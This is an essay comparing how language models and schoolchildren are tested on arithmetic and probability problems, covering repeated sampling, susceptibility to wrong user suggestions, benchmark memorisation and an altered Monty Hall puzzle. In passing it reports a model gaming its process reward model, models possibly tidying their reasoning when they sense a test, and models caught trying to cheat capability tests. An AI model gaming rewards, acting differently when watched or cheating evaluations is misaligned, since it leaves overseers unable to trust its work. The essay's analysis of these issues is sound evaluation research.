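A researcher can give a model the same problem a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, but can't do this with a pupil, who gets tired, remembers the last question and may have only ten minutes to spare. If a model makes a certain mistake in 2 percent of its attempts, there is about a 90 percent chance that the mistake won't appear in five attempts (0.98⁵), while in a thousand attempts it will appear about 20 times. Because these attempts all use one problem, a good test also needs many different problems.

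Controlled comparisons are also easier with models than with pupils. Avena and colleagues repeated their exercises with a wrong suggestion from the user. Accuracy fell by 11 percent on average when they suggested only a wrong answer, by 7 percent when they added a faulty justification of their own, and by 34 percent when they used a wrong solution that one of the models had written earlier. With pupils, they would have needed a separate group for each condition, and the groups might not have been equally able. Cheng and colleagues copied the activity of a network's layers from one problem into another, which nobody can do with a pupil's brain activity.

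Training makes language models harder to compare with pupils. A pupil may learn what a teacher likes to see, but reinforcement learning changes a model's weights over thousands of solutions, in whatever direction raises the score. As a result, one of Agrawal and colleagues' models learned to write steps that its process reward model scored highly, without getting more answers right.

A good test can lose its value in the same way. If a developer adds thousands of inconsistent comparisons to the training problems, the model might learn to work out who has more, or it might learn a new rule, "follow the keyword, unless the sentence starts with the person whose number is given, then do the opposite." If Alice has 8 apples, this rule correctly gives Bob 5 when "Alice has 3 more than Bob" and 11 when "Bob has 3 more than Alice". Because the rule is right for every problem of this form, more of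 them could not expose it. The researcher would have to change something else, for instance by asking how many apples the two have together.

### Tests that the solver may know

Pupils adapt to tests as well. Benny changed his answers to match the key, and pupils who give the captain's age may be following the didactic contract. But few pupils have read the research that the questions come from, whereas a language model may well have been trained on it. Ye and colleagues point out that training on a nearly identical problem with different numbers could help a model almost as much as training on the original.

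Memorised answers don't explain every high score. OpenAI's o3 did as well on Strohmaier and colleagues' new versions of the PISA problems as on the published ones. It can't have memorised the answers to the new versions, though it may have been trained on many similar problems.

Familiarity made more difference to the probability puzzles. With one exception, the models in Avena and colleagues' study were almost perfect on famous paradoxes, but their scores fell by more than 20 percent on average when the researchers disguised the same puzzles. Models without written reasoning did worst. The fall only roughly measures how much memory helped the models. Some of the stronger models recognised the puzzle despite the disguise, which would make the fall understate the help from memory, and a disguised puzzle may also be harder to read, which would make the fall overstate it.

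An altered version of the Monty Hall problem gives clearer evidence, because remembering the original leads to the wrong answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant a switch, which wins the car two times in three.

In the altered version, one door hides a car and the other two hide sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a great deal. The host can't tell the sheep apart and randomly opens one of the other doors with a sheep behind it. This reveals the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

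Imagine six games in which the contestant's first door hides each of the three things twice:

| Behind the first door | Games | Games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| The valuable sheep | 2 | 2 |
| The car | 2 | 1 |
| The ordinary sheep | 2 | 0 |

In two of the three games where the host shows the ordinary sheep, the contestant already has the right door, so it is better not to switch. Several models answered "switch", the well-known solution to the original Monty Hall problem. This problem works like 63 − 29 in the subtraction test, because the remembered solution and the correct one give different answers, so the mistake suggests where it came from.

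Writing new problems, as Opedal and colleagues did, is the simplest way to avoid testing a model on problems from its training data. Ye and colleagues went further by keeping every solution pattern in the test out of the training data, which was possible only because they trained the model themselves.

A model can't remember the answer to a new apple problem, but it might still work out that it is being tested, because the problem looks like a test question. The right answer is 5 either way, so this probably matters more for the written working, which could become tidier when a marker seems likely to read it. Monitors that watch AI systems at work often read such reasoning too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The institute has also caught models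 trying to cheat in tests of their abilities.
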